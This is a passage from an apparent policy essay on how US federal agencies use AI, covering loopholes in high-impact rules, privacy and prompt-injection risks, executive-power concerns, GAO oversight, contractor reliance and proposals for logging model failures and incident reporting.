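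The "principal basis" test also leaves a loophole. If a caseworker approves nearly everything a model recommends, an agency could claim that the caseworker made the decisions. Agencies presumed 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would be much harder to evade, though it would also cover a larger number of harmless tools.

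Privacy and data security are strong reasons to be careful about which data a model can reach. Agencies hold tax, medical and immigration records, and AI makes it easy to combine them for purposes nobody agreed to. A model that reads outside documents can also follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them, which is called prompt injection. Approved platforms and limited permissions reduce these risks. A ban on AI probably wouldn't reduce them, because some employees would paste government documents into a chatbot on their own phones.

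The objection about executive power is harder to answer. An office at the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested using AI to make sure agencies follow "presidential direction and presidential intent". Presidents are entitled to have lawful orders carried out. But with AI, a few loyal officials could do in an afternoon a search that once needed the cooperation of many civil servants, some of whom might have objected to a bad order or leaked it.

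Overseers can use the same technology. GAO has a tool that searches audits of organizations that receive federal money and predicts where problems are likely. This is at best a partial answer to the objection, because GAO can only recommend changes. Libertarians have particular reason to take the objection seriously, since limits on the government's own use of AI would restrict developers very little. Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to analyze Americans' personal data in bulk, so that limits on surveillance would not depend on a company's terms of service.

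### Does using AI help an agency track it?

People learn what a released model does badly by using it every day. A tax examiner will soon notice if it invents legal citations. But she is unlikely to discover through routine paperwork whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and she learns nothing about unreleased models. Security staff are the main exception, because when they use a model to look for flaws, they see fairly directly what an attacker could do with it.

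Contractors may be learning more from the government's use of AI than its own employees are. They helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of the uses not yet deployed. According to Brookings, the government has posted only 160 full-time jobs since the start of 2025 that explicitly require AI expertise.

Agencies also do little to collect what their staff have learned. The Pentagon's working group on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the division that runs it had filled only three of its ten positions by February, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. An earlier GAO review found that some agencies, including the Pentagon, had policies that barred them from collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Under those conditions, the government could learn very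 little from millions of users.

The government could keep better records at little cost. GSA could log which models fail at which tasks on USAi and send the results to CAISI, with personal information removed. A Senate bill would also make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report incidents. Even a hands-off government could accept that requirement, since any large customer may ask its suppliers to report faults. CAISI should be free to publish what it learns without GSA's approval, because GSA has reason to play down the failures of products it has just offered to the whole government.
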